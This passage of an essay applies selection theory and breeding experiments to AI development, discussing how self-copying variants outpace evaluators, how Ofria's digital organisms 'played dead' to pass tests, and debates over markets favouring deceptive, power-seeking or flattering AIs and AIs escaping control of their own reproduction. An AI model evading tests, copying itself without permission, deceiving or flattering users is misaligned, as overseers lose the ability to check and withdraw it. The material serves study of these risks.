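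All of this matters only if copiers have an advantage in copying. There is some reason to expect one, since variants that spend time on the evaluator's task have less time to copy themselves. *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success* describes the same conflict in microbes, where natural selection favours the fastest-growing cells and artificial selection generally favours traits that are costly to the individual. But the size of the advantage depends on the system, and it is zero if variants cannot copy themselves.

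### Removing copiers by inspection

Some designers would rather delete copiers than give them a lower weight. Suppose the number of workers stays constant, the copiers double *k* times between inspections, and each inspection catches a fraction *p* of them. One copier becomes 2ᵏ, of which (1 − *p*) × 2ᵏ survive, so the number of copiers falls only if

*p* > 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

To leave fewer copiers than there were at the start, an inspection must catch over 50 percent of them after one doubling and over 99.9 percent after ten. Ten doublings turn 100 copiers into 102,400, and an inspection that catches 99 percent of those leaves 1,024, about ten times as many as at the start.

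The frequency of inspections matters more than the share of copiers each one catches. If an inspection catches only 60 percent but takes place after every doubling, 100 copiers become 200 and then fall to 80, and after ten doublings about 11 are left. This requires ten inspections instead of one.

This calculation assumes that every copier has the same chance of getting caught each time. Suppose instead that one of the 100 has a feature that the inspection can't detect, and that its copies inherit the feature. The inspection catches all the others at once, which looks like a success rate of 99 percent. After ten doublings there are 1,024 undetectable copiers, however often anyone has inspected, and the catch rate has dropped to zero. In the terms of the Price equation, evading inspection is a heritable trait with a positive covariance with fitness, so the catch rate in the first round says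 little about later ones. (How to inspect in practice belongs to a later section.)

### Rebuilding each round from the archive

The problem disappears if the surrounding program starts every round from the evaluator's archive and discards all other copies. Copies that a variant makes between evaluations then leave no descendants in the next round, so its fitness *w*ᵢ equals the evaluator's weight *e*ᵢ, and the selection term becomes Cov(*e*, *z*)/*ē*. In the example, the ratio of workers to copiers grows by 10 percent every round, whether a round contains 20 cycles or 2,000. Copiers that start at 1 percent fall to about 0.09 percent after 25 rounds.

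Discarding everything is equivalent to an inspection that catches 100 percent of copiers, but it is easier. The program deletes whatever it didn't start itself, so it doesn't have to recognise copiers, and a copier gains nothing by resembling a worker. However, the program must reach every copy. If 1 percent of the copies survive on a forgotten server, ten doublings again leave the copiers ten times as numerous as before.

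The number of copies a variant has can also affect selection through the archive. The program should store versions and itself set how many copies of each to start. If it filled the archive by sampling from whatever was running, the most numerous variants would take up most of the places. A variant might also use its extra copies to get a better score, for example by having 50 of them work on one test, and copying would then affect *e*.

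Rebuilding from the archive discards whatever the variants learned or improved during the round, unless the evaluator admits the changed versions. Sometimes this loses very little. In *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities*, Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of microbes that could use their food to break down toxins or to grow. At the start of each round the program reset every species to ten cells per group, which cancelled the lead of the fast-growing species. But it carried over the mutants within each species, and after 50 rounds the species put less food into breaking down toxins and more into growth. The groups' performance hardly changed, because there were now more cells breaking down toxins. Vessman and colleagues conclude that an experimenter could rebuild the groups from the frozen ancestors each time.

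The simulation also shows that the restraint has to stay in place. Once the program stopped both resetting the numbers and selecting, the best groups' scores fell by an average of 0.21 points over 25 rounds, nearly all of the 0.22 points that selection had added.

### Selecting whole teams

A designer may be able to score only the joint output of a team of agents. The Price equation then applies at two levels. Let *P* be the share of self-copiers in a team and *W* the team's fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. In the form that *The Price equation program* (2018), also by Frank, gives for this case,

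Δ*P̄* = Cov(*W*, *P*) + E(*W*Δ*P*).

The covariance is now the effect of selection between teams, and the other term is the effect of what happens inside them.

Suppose two teams are the same size, and self-copiers make up 20 percent of the first and 60 percent of the second, for a mean of 40 percent. The designer gives 60 percent of the next round to the first team, which is more honest. This makes *W* 1.2 for the first team and 0.8 for the second, and the mean falls 4 points, to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 percent. Growth of the copiers inside each team then adds 5 points, so the mean ends 1 point higher than it started, although the designer chose correctly. To break even, the designer would have had to give the first team 62.5 percent of the round.

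Giving it the whole round would bring the mean down to 20 percent before growth and 25 percent after. But all teams would then descend from one team, and if they no longer differed, the covariance would be zero and the designer could not select among them. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that there is no general reason to expect either selection between groups or selection within them to prevail.

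Lee, Shou and Park (2025), in *The success of artificial selection for collective composition*, used a model of mixed groups of fast-growing and slow-growing cells to calculate when selection between groups can overcome growth within them. In each round, ten groups start with 1,000 cells each and grow for a fixed time, during which the ratio of fast to slow cells rises by about 15 percent. The group whose share of fast growers is closest to a target then supplies the cells for the next ten groups. Selection could reach a target of 90 percent fast growers from any starting share. When the target was 50 percent, the share always settled near 70 percent. Selection could hold the share at 10 percent if it started low, but groups that started at 45 percent also ended up near 70 percent.

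A rough calculation with these settings, ignoring mutation, shows why the starting share of fast growers matters. When half of the cells are fast growers, growth raises their share by about 3.6 percentage points per round, and picking the best of ten groups lowers it by only about 3.2. When a tenth of the cells are fast growers, growth raises their share by 1.4 points and picking lowers it by about 2.2. A designer who selects teams might therefore be able to keep self-copiers rare, but unable to make them rare again with the same rule once they are common. In the one-level calculation, the copiers' share did not affect which type won.

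Lee and colleagues found that having more groups to choose from helped only slightly and that longer growth made fewer targets attainable. Smaller starting groups helped much more. With 700 cells or fewer, every target was attainable, because small random samples differ more from one another and so give selection more variation to act on. A designer of AI teams could create this variation deliberately instead of relying on chance, by assembling some teams with no known copiers.

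### One step at a time

The Price equation uses the present shares, fitnesses and trait values to calculate the change in the trait's average over a single step. The new average isn't enough to calculate the next change. According to *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection*, Lewontin seems to have been the first to notice this. The next step needs a new covariance, which depends on further details of how the trait varies in the population. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) also concludes that only the full distribution of the trait is enough.

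Extrapolating from one step can therefore give badly wrong estimates. With 20 cycles per round, copiers that start at 1 percent of the population gain about 0.11 points in the first round. At that pace they would need roughly 450 rounds to reach half the population, ten times as many as they actually need. The covariance grows as the two types become more evenly mixed, so copiers gain about 2.6 points a round by the time they make up half the population.

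In the team example, the covariance shrinks instead. If the designer keeps favouring the first team's descendants by 1.5 to 1, selection between teams subtracts 4.0 points in the first round, 3.7 in the second and 3.2 in the third, because the other team has fewer places left to lose. If growth inside the teams still adds 5 points a round, the designer's selection offsets less of it each time.

Critics have gone further and called the equation empty. Frank quotes van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to a footballer's advice to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, in the sense that it rearranges definitions, and says he used the phrase before they did. But he replies that no other method could predict more from the same assumptions. Gardner answers that a child learning football does need to hear that goals decide the game. Both sides have a point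 for an engineer, because the equation shows which quantities to measure but can't supply their values. The forecast of a takeover in round 45 comes entirely from the added assumption that *e* and *c* stay constant.

That assumption is least safe when the variants can improve. With 9 cycles between evaluations, the workers win as long as the copiers gain less than about 1.06 percent per cycle. If a better copying routine raises that gain from 1 percent to 1.2 percent, the copiers gain 11.3 percent per round from copying, and evaluating every 9 cycles is no longer often enough for the workers to win.

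## Experiments in which bred populations evolved against the breeder's aim

Real populations have behaved much like the invented workers and copiers in these calculations. Experimenters have bred molecules, programs, hens and bacteria, and some of them got something other than what they wanted. This usually happened because the variants copied themselves between evaluations, behaved differently in the test than outside it, or competed with other members of a selected group. The simplest case is a population that nobody evaluated.

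### Tierra, where nobody ranked the programs

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started Tierra with a single program in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. This ancestor was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. The programs took turns on simulated processors. Once the memory was about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper removed programs, roughly oldest first, though programs that produced errors moved up the queue. Copying flipped about one bit in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so 3 to 8 percent of the ancestor's copies contained a mistake.

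One such mistake produced a parasite. The ancestor measures its length by searching for a pattern of four instructions that marks its end. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 makes the copying routine's marker look like the end marker. A program with this fault measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much into its offspring, which therefore has no copying routine. But programs in Tierra can run, though not overwrite, one another's code, so the 45-instruction program uses the copying routine of any complete program close enough in memory. It copies faster than its host because it is shorter. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

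Ray then found 79-instruction programs that resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite that got past the resistance. Some 80-instruction programs drove the parasites extinct by capturing their processor time and using it to copy themselves. Their descendants included 61-instruction programs that could copy themselves only next to similar neighbours, and 27-instruction cheats that exploited this cooperation. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, the shortest program to arise had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

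Parasites fail when complete programs become scarce, so the two rose and fell in cycles instead of the fastest copier taking over. In one trial, Ray switched off mutation and put 20 sizes of self-copying program together. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest remained. When he added a parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite, were still present after 35 million instructions.

Ray never selected programs himself, but he could steer the population by changing its environment. If every program got the same number of instructions per turn, short programs had the advantage. If longer programs got proportionally longer turns, size made no difference. If their turns were longer still, genomes usually grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. A designer can therefore influence an openly selected population by changing how resources are shared out. This is much weaker than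 controlling reproduction, because Ray could favor small programs without knowing that they would be parasites.

Ray also couldn't always keep a population alive. Two communities died out soon after the typical length of their programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, while the error rate stayed the same. At the copying error rates Ray usually used, only about 37 to 67 percent of the copies of a 1,000-instruction program are free of mistakes. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) observe in *Embodied artificial evolution* that keeping a population at a given size is trivial in a genetic algorithm, where a central program makes the copies, but preventing explosion or extinction can be hard when individuals reproduce by themselves.

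### Survival as a test

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, tried to get useful work out of small self-copying neural networks by making their survival depend on a task. The networks live in a row of cells. At every time step, each network has some chance of placing an altered copy of itself in a neighbouring cell if that cell is empty. A network that fails at its task dies, which frees its cell. No score determines which networks reproduce, so those that live longer leave more copies.

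This worked well for balancing a pole on a moving cart. After about 300 networks had lived, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants filled the row. In the video game Pong, a network died when its opponent scored. The population settled on holding the paddle in one spot from which the computer opponent always returned the ball to the same place, so the rally never ended. In Space Invaders, winning also ended the game and the network's life, so the networks shot every alien except one and then dodged its fire.

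The rules rewarded staying alive, which was not the same as winning. Schmidgall and Hays found that this mismatch was smaller when a network had to keep earning energy by doing its task. Even then, a robot arm that earned energy by touching targets spun rapidly through every possible target position, until the researchers made movement use up energy. Networks can therefore exploit a survival rule just as they can exploit a score. A survival rule can be harder to correct, because the networks keep copying themselves while the engineer works out what is wrong.

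### Viral RNA bred for speed

Sol Spiegelman's test-tube experiments, which Lewontin used to show that selection needs no organisms, began with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a strand of RNA, which an enzyme called replicase copies. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman asked what would happen to this RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible.

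They mixed the RNA with replicase and building blocks, let it copy for 20 minutes, and moved 0.02 millilitres of the mixture into a fresh 0.25-millilitre reaction. They repeated this 74 times. Since each transfer carried over about a twelfth of the molecules, any type that multiplied less than about twelvefold in a round declined in number. The team later shortened the rounds to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes, to keep favouring the molecules that finished copying first.

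By the end, the RNA had lost 83 percent of its length and produced new molecules 15 times as fast as the original. A factor of about 6 came from the shorter length, since the same amount of material makes six times as many molecules when each is 17 percent of the original size. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from assembling RNA faster.

The population lost its ability to infect bacteria much sooner. Mills and colleagues found no infectious RNA after the fourth transfer, when the rounds still lasted 20 minutes. In a bacterium, the virus needs the instructions for its protein coat and its part of the replicase. The experimenters supplied the replicase in the tube, and no molecule needed a coat there, so those instructions only made copying take longer.

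The experimenters had predicted that the RNA would shrink, but the same outcome would have been a failure for a laboratory that wanted a large stock of working virus. Measuring infectivity after every transfer, as Mills and colleagues did in the early rounds, would not have prevented its loss, because the measurements did not affect which molecules went into the next tube. The RNA was copied between transfers, and each transfer favoured the most numerous molecules. To keep the virus working, the laboratory could have passed each batch through living bacteria and started the next tube from the viruses that came out.

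The researchers could have stopped the copying at any time by withholding the enzyme. They also froze every sample, so they could have gone back to an earlier one. But being able to stop or restart a process gives no control over its direction while it runs.

### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

Charles Ofria's experiment is closer to the situation of an engineer who wants to restrain AI variants, because his evaluator was meant to stop copying from getting faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, includes the experiment. Ofria was studying how digital organisms, which are self-copying programs, cope with high mutation rates. An organism that performed certain computing tasks could run its code faster and so copy itself faster. To study resistance to harmful mutations separately from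 this advantage, Ofria tried to keep copying rates from rising.

Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the system returned it to the population. Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to climb.

The test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time, while the normal environment gave them varying ones. Some mutants happened to stop copying when they received the test inputs. They looked harmless in the test, so the system let them through, and they then copied faster than their rivals in the normal environment. Lehman and colleagues describe the organisms as "playing dead" in front of a predator. The organisms did not have to understand that they were being tested, because the system removed every fast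 copier that lacked this response.

Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. The organisms could no longer recognise the test by its inputs, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of appearing slow during the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster in the population.

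Unlike the first failure, the second occurred because each mutant faced one test and could then multiply without another until it mutated again. Suppose a mutant has a 50 percent chance of passing and afterwards leaves 10 percent more copies per generation than its rivals. The test halves its expected numbers once, but its faster growth makes up for that within eight generations (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), and every later generation is a gain. Even a perfectly realistic test can therefore fail if the variants copy themselves for long enough after passing it.

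Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the running population and immediately removing any organism that would have out-copied its ancestors. An organism could no longer avoid removal by copying slowly at one particular moment, because it was now measured while reproducing in the population itself. This solution suited Ofria's problem because a fast copier did no harm before its removal. Measurement in normal operation would come too late for a fault that does its damage the first time it appears.

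The account gives no copying rates, number of runs or time to each failure, so it doesn't show how quickly such evasion evolves. The editors also chose the collection's 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising. The stories show that selection can defeat a careful test, but not how often it does.

### Weeds that look like the crop

Farmers unintentionally ran a similar test for centuries. People who weed by hand pull up the plants they can tell apart from the crop, and the weeds they miss set seed. In rice fields, one form of barnyard grass has the upright stems and green leaf bases of young rice, while its common relatives tend to sprawl and often have reddish bases. Biologists call this resemblance Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

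Weeds that look like the crop can spread quickly even if the farmer spots them only modestly less often than conspicuous weeds. Suppose weeding leaves 5 percent of the conspicuous plants and 50 percent of the lookalikes. The ratio of lookalikes to conspicuous plants then grows tenfold each season, so lookalikes that start at one in a thousand are about as common as the others after three seasons. Seeds that lie dormant in the soil would slow this. Weeding harder may not help, because it can widen the gap between the two survival rates.

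Barnyard grass reproduces without the farmer's help, but false flax, a weed of flax fields, depended on farmers for much of its spread. Farmers used winnowing to separate its seeds from flax seeds, since moving air carries lighter seeds further. The false flax that grew among flax evolved seeds that the air carries about as far as flax seeds. Although farmers controlled much of the weed's reproduction, they sowed it with the next crop because winnowing could no longer separate the two kinds of seed.

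Nobody recorded these changes generation by generation, so what we know of their history comes mostly from old seeds and comparisons between living plants. The result can also benefit the farmer. Vavilov argued that rye began as a weed in wheat and barley and became a crop in places too harsh for wheat.

Farmers who plant rice in rows can pull up everything that grows between the rows. Looking like rice doesn't protect a weed from this test, because a weed can inherit green leaf bases but not a place in the row. Deleting every program that the surrounding software didn't start works for the same reason.

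### Hens chosen by the cage

In the experiments so far, the variants did at least some of their own copying. Selection can go wrong even when a breeder decides which animals have offspring, as with poultry, if the animals affect one another. Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death. A hen may lay well partly because she takes food from her neighbours or injures them, so choosing the best layers can mean choosing the most aggressive birds.

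Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed hens with the same father together and selected or rejected each family as a whole. The experiment began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. These are the results for the selected line in shared cages:

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
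| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The mortality figures are for generations 2 and 6, and most of the improvement had come by generation 3. In generation 6, hens from an unselected control line, caged alone, had a mortality of 9.1 percent, so the selected hens survived about as well in shared cages as ordinary hens did alone. A comparison with ordinary hens in shared cages that same year would have shown more directly how much of the change came from breeding.

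The benefit of choosing birds by cage is better documented than the size of the harm from choosing them individually, as ordinary breeding does. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* presents Muir's work as a contest between choosing the best layer in each cage and choosing the best cages. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, also report that individual selection from the same base population made survival worse. But Muir's 1996 summary mentions only the group-selected line and the control. A companion study, Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, adds a commercial strain, which would have differed from the other birds in many ways.

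Muir and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with two lines of quail, both bred for weight at 43 days in cages of 16. In one line, birds with the same father shared a cage. In the other, they spread each family across cages. They ranked the birds in both lines by the same statistical method, using records of relatives and counting a bird that died as weighing nothing. Over 17 overlapping rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6 percent in the family cages and 8.5 percent in the mixed ones.

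The team's estimates of how genes affected weight explain most of the poor result in the mixed cages. The variance of a bird's genetic effect on its own weight was 24.6, and the covariance between this effect and its effect on each cage mate was −1.2. A bird whose genes make it 1 gram heavier therefore makes each cage mate lighter by 1.2/24.6, or about 0.05 grams, on average. Its 15 cage mates together lose 0.73 grams, so the cage gains only 0.27 grams. If the effect on each cage mate stayed the same in larger cages, breeding from the heaviest birds would make the flock lighter once a bird had 21 or more cage mates.

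Housing relatives together helps because they share many genes. When a bird in a family cage has genes that make it bully its neighbours, it lowers the records of other birds that carry those genes, so the family scores badly. In a mixed cage, the bullying lowers the records of other families.

Selection could miss the breeder's aim here because birds in the same cage competed with each other, and individual scores didn't account for that rivalry. Selecting whole families corrects this but quickly reduces variation, since few families contribute to the next generation. Muir and colleagues calculate that giving the group's performance 20 percent of the weight in the selection score would come close to the best result while allowing more families to contribute.

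### Microbes that grow instead of working

Muir's remedy of selecting whole groups works less well for microbes because, unlike hens, they reproduce throughout the test. When microbiologists score a whole flask of bacteria, for instance on how much of a toxin it breaks down, selection between flasks has to outweigh selection among the cells multiplying within each flask, as in the two-level Price equation.

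Idle cells can become the majority even when working cells grow only modestly slower. Suppose idle cells double seven times per round, while cells that divert a tenth of their growth to the job double 6.3 times. If each round starts from a random sample of the last flask, idle cells rise from 1 percent to 56 percent in ten rounds. Choosing the best of several flasks slows this rise but, as in Lee and colleagues' model, may not reverse it. The rise happens because cells copy themselves between evaluations and compete inside the selected unit, and selecting by group addresses only the competition.

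Chance also makes choosing among groups less reliable. A flask may score best because it happened to start with more of the productive cells, and its offspring flasks may not start with the same mix.

Lehman and colleagues describe a digital experiment that shows how a trait can persist even when it lowers fitness. Researchers used a simulation called Aevol to evolve organisms that secreted a molecule useful to all their neighbours. When the researchers then raised the fitness penalty for making the molecule, most populations soon lost the ability, but some kept it every time this second stage was repeated. In those populations, the genes for secretion often overlapped with genes the organism needed to live, so a mutation that stopped secretion usually damaged those genes too. The overlap had arisen by chance, but a designer could try to create something similar by making useful work and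 survival depend on the same code. This protects the trait only while variants can't rewrite the code to separate the two functions.

### How far these cases carry over to AI

Mutation was blind in all of these populations, whereas an AI can design its successors. This makes *accidental* evolution less likely. According to Ray, a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks the program, so he gave Tierra a language of 32 instructions that tolerates errors. Copying mistakes in an AI's files would probably break it long before they produced anything like a parasite. An AI that edits code on purpose has less of this difficulty. For example, about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children could still edit code.

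Design also speeds up the kind of evasion that Ofria encountered, because an AI that noticed how the test differed from normal use could write a response into its successor in a single step. It could also combine several changes that are useless alone, which blind evolution has trouble doing. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues recount, digital organisms evolved the ability to tell whether two numbers are equal in only about half of the populations, and in two cases they did so by way of a mutation that halved fitness.

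But a designer, unlike mutation, can also aim at what people want. A blind process keeps producing idle cells and parasites however often the experimenter removes them, while a designer that shares its users' aims could leave them out. Foresight therefore makes the outcome depend more on the designer's aims than on the rate of copying, and experiments on hens and RNA can't show what those aims would be.

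AI development also has far fewer generations. This protects well against traits with a small advantage, which need hundreds of generations to spread, and against abilities that take many steps to build. When Ray gave size no advantage, his populations stayed close to the ancestor's length for at least 178 million instructions before they changed abruptly. Having few generations protects much less against the loss of something the evaluator doesn't reward. The virus stopped being infectious within about four transfers, though each spanned several doublings. If people judge an agent only by speed, a slow safety check in its code might not last long either, and an AI designing the agent could remove it in the first generation. Selection can also work quickly in the breeder's favour when the differences between families are large, as with Muir's hens, which made most of their improvement within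 about three generations.

The number of variants also affects what selection can produce. Mills and colleagues put 0.2 micrograms of RNA, or roughly 100 billion molecules, in the first tube, so even very rare variants had a chance to arise and spread. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 iterations and produced far fewer variants. With so few, rare faults seldom appear and chance plays a larger part in which lineages grow, so selection alone is less likely to produce something like Ofria's evasive organisms unless the variants can multiply outside the search.

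Tierra's programs, the RNA, Ofria's organisms, barnyard grass and the microbes could all copy themselves or were given the means to. Their lessons about copying between evaluations apply to AI only where variants can start copies without permission. The lessons from the hens and quail don't depend on this, because people decided which birds reproduced. A developer who ranks agents by individual output while the agents share a computing budget could likewise breed agents that do well at the others' expense, even if none can copy itself.

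## When many firms and users do the choosing

Muir decided which hens had chicks, but nobody makes that kind of choice for the whole AI market. Developers decide which models to train and release, other companies decide which ones to build into products, and users decide which ones to keep using. Each chooses among variants from outside, as an evaluator does. If their combined choices still count as directed search, people can improve the search by choosing better, but if they amount to open selection, a careful choice by one firm or user may make little difference.

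### Competition as the breeder

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that people could oversee AI development and still have little say in what AIs become like. In his story, a company finds that its AI rarely needs correcting and stops checking the work to save money, and its rivals must follow or fall behind. Some firms also tell their agents not to get caught breaking the law, instead of never to break it. These agents have more options, so they tend to do better, and other firms copy them. After many rounds of this, deceptive and power-seeking agents are common, although no firm set out to build them. Hendrycks calls these agents selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whatever they intend.

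The argument relies on a broad view of heredity. Hendrycks holds that a new AI need only resemble earlier ones, which it will if developers customise an old model, reuse its training data or imitate its behaviour. Customer demand then adds to a design's fitness. It doesn't matter that models depend on people to copy them. As bturtel argues in *Darwin's LLMs*, organisms aren't copied whole either. Their traits are copied, and a trait can spread no matter who copies it. On this view, the distinction between breeding and natural selection matters little, because a firm that breeds its AI to beat the competition is applying the market's standard rather than its own.

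Hendrycks uses the web browser as one of his examples. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a large built-in advantage, since users couldn't remove it and needed it for certain websites. People still abandoned it once it became slow, unstable and insecure, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so a design spread from one company's product into its rival's without any single evaluator deciding it should. The example supports the claim that a market can select with nobody in charge, but not the claim that the winners will be selfish, because the features that helped Chrome, such as tabs and pop-up blockers, were ones that users could see and wanted.

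That second claim depends on traits that buyers can't see. Hendrycks notes that an AI may sell well by only appearing useful, and AI Safety Book's *evolutionary pressures* likewise predicts that people will copy the models that *seem* more useful.

Hendrycks's argument is stronger when applied to the firms themselves. Suppose a careful firm and a careless one start at the same size, and the careful firm grows by 20 percent a year while the careless one grows by 30. After ten years the careless firm has about 69 percent of their combined business. Nobody controlled the overall mix, even though each firm controlled its own AIs throughout. But carelessness may not actually help a firm grow faster. Boudry cites the commentator Will Rinehart, who argues that pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

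### Many breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that the AI market is competitive but deny that this makes the selection blind. They claim only that it isn't clear that even a ruthless market would favour selfish traits while intelligent people do the planning, which leaves Hendrycks to show that it would. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* reprints the abstract where they make this claim.

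In his later essay, Boudry adds that medieval farmers and dog owners had no central breeding programme either. Thousands of them made their own choices, often without thinking of it as breeding, and he regards this "multi-breeder" arrangement as the normal form of domestication. Companies, regulators and consumers now push AIs towards obedience and helpfulness in the same scattered way. Because they also want different things, Boudry thinks they are less likely to arrive at one type of AI, such as a power-hungry one. Dog breeders also produced many different types. According to Human Progress, they selected hard against attacks on people and wanted aggression only towards other animals, as in pit bulls and rottweilers.

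Having many choosers protects only against traits they disagree about, though. Dog owners prefer different coats, but they agree that they don't want to be bitten, and a bite is hard to miss. Most people enjoy praise. If customers rate flattery highly, and a thousand firms each keep the model their customers rate highest, those firms will all independently end up with models that flatter. Boudry lists sycophancy among the results of the pressure to please. This fits his definition of domestication, but it means that domestication can produce an AI that is worse for the people who chose it.

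Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) asks whether a pattern from biology has a parallel when consumers choose AI models. A woman's preference for unfaithful men can persist although it is bad for her, because her sons may inherit their father's habits and have many children. The parallel is loose, since a user's taste doesn't pass to the next model along with the trait. But a developer that trains on user ratings does pass that taste on, and a model that people use every day may change what they like.

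### After the developer lets go

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction between breeding and blind evolution, but doubt that breeders will stay in charge. Their paper's abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines a breeder scenario as one in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Neither definition covers the case in which people may still set the criteria after losing control of reproduction.

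Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, fall into that gap. Anyone with enough computing power can copy such a model, alter it and publish the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry, and they stress that selection happens at several stages. Later stages can bring back traits the developer selected against. A developer may select for docility, but then platforms select for engagement, criminals for skill at attack, and sellers for whatever is ready soonest.

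Boudry concedes that this can happen but denies that it is blind. He argues that a person who breeds an AI for cybercrime is still a breeder, and he compares engagement bait to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. In his account, the harm comes from people who wanted profit. He seems right about where the purpose comes from, and that is a good reason not to describe such an AI as selfish, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to withdraw the model.

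Boudry's scattered choosers may be less likely to converge on a dangerous AI, but they are also much less likely to get rid of one. Suppose 1,000 people hold a copy of a faulty model, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that they all delete it is about 1 in 23,000. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it with a single decision.

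Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would close the gap by preventing uncontrolled copying. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, human control of AI reproduction must be centralised and "absolute and complete", because any weaker control selects for variants that escape it. Published model weights already fail that standard. However, selection cannot act among unaltered copies of the same weights, just as it cannot act among identical worms.

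### The exchange of 2026

The paper appeared in PNAS on 20 April 2026. Boudry answered it in an essay and then in a shorter PNAS commentary, and Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July. Their reply rests mainly on precaution and doesn't return to the argument about many breeders. They argue that lack of certainty is no reason to put off action when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They also argue that usefulness trades off against controllability, and that an AI able to deceive people gains leverage over them, whether the deception evolved or came from training. The AI could use that leverage to gain the ability to replicate, which would make it possible for a breeder scenario to become an ecosystem.

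They add that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments (a later section covers the evidence), but say that this is not yet a result of evolution. So they and Boudry agree that blind evolution has not begun among deployed AIs, but disagree about how near it is.

Boudry objects that precaution also does harm. He blames it for needless deaths from air pollution where countries gave up nuclear power, and for blindness that vitamin-enriched rice could have prevented. He accepts a narrower principle against irreversible catastrophe and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides therefore differ less in practice than their tone suggests, at least over agents that copy themselves. They differ more over ordinary products, where Boudry sees domestication. In a letter published on 10 July, Rana and Singh count engagement and market performance as selection pressures,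 alongside rewards and benchmarks. An audit based on their view would cover an AI's customers as well as its tests.

### A small market with real models

The exchange contained many analogies but little data on markets. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) provided some data in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

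In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. A third group had no money and lost two randomly chosen agents each round, which showed the effect of rewriting the prompts alone. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

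| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for tokens sharply reduced accuracy, which the charge did not take into account. The model does long multiplication better when it writes out the steps, so prompts that saved tokens also produced wrong answers. By the end, the prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents never learned the payment rule or their own results, so they could not have been scheming. In the group without selection, answers became, if anything, longer and better, although that change could be chance. Selection for using fewer tokens more than offset it. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

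By the definitions used here, this experiment is directed search with a bad evaluator, because the experimenters' program made every copy and ranked the agents by profit. Pilgrim and colleagues liken the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic score. Hendrycks could take the result as a demonstration that competition spreads traits nobody asked for, but the buyers in the second market pay for any number they receive, and real buyers of arithmetic would soon notice wrong answers.

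The experiment's final averages allow a rough estimate of how often buyers would have to check answers in a market that charges for tokens and fines every error a buyer catches. At the experiment's prices, the careful agents (443 tokens, 94 percent right) would beat the terse ones (160 tokens, 10 percent right) only if buyers checked more than about 67 percent of answers. If tokens cost a quarter as much, checking 17 percent would be enough. Nobody has run this version, and agents would adapt to the new prices. Still, the estimate suggests that a market that fines errors can favor terse, inaccurate agents if checking and tokens are both expensive.

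### GPT-4o

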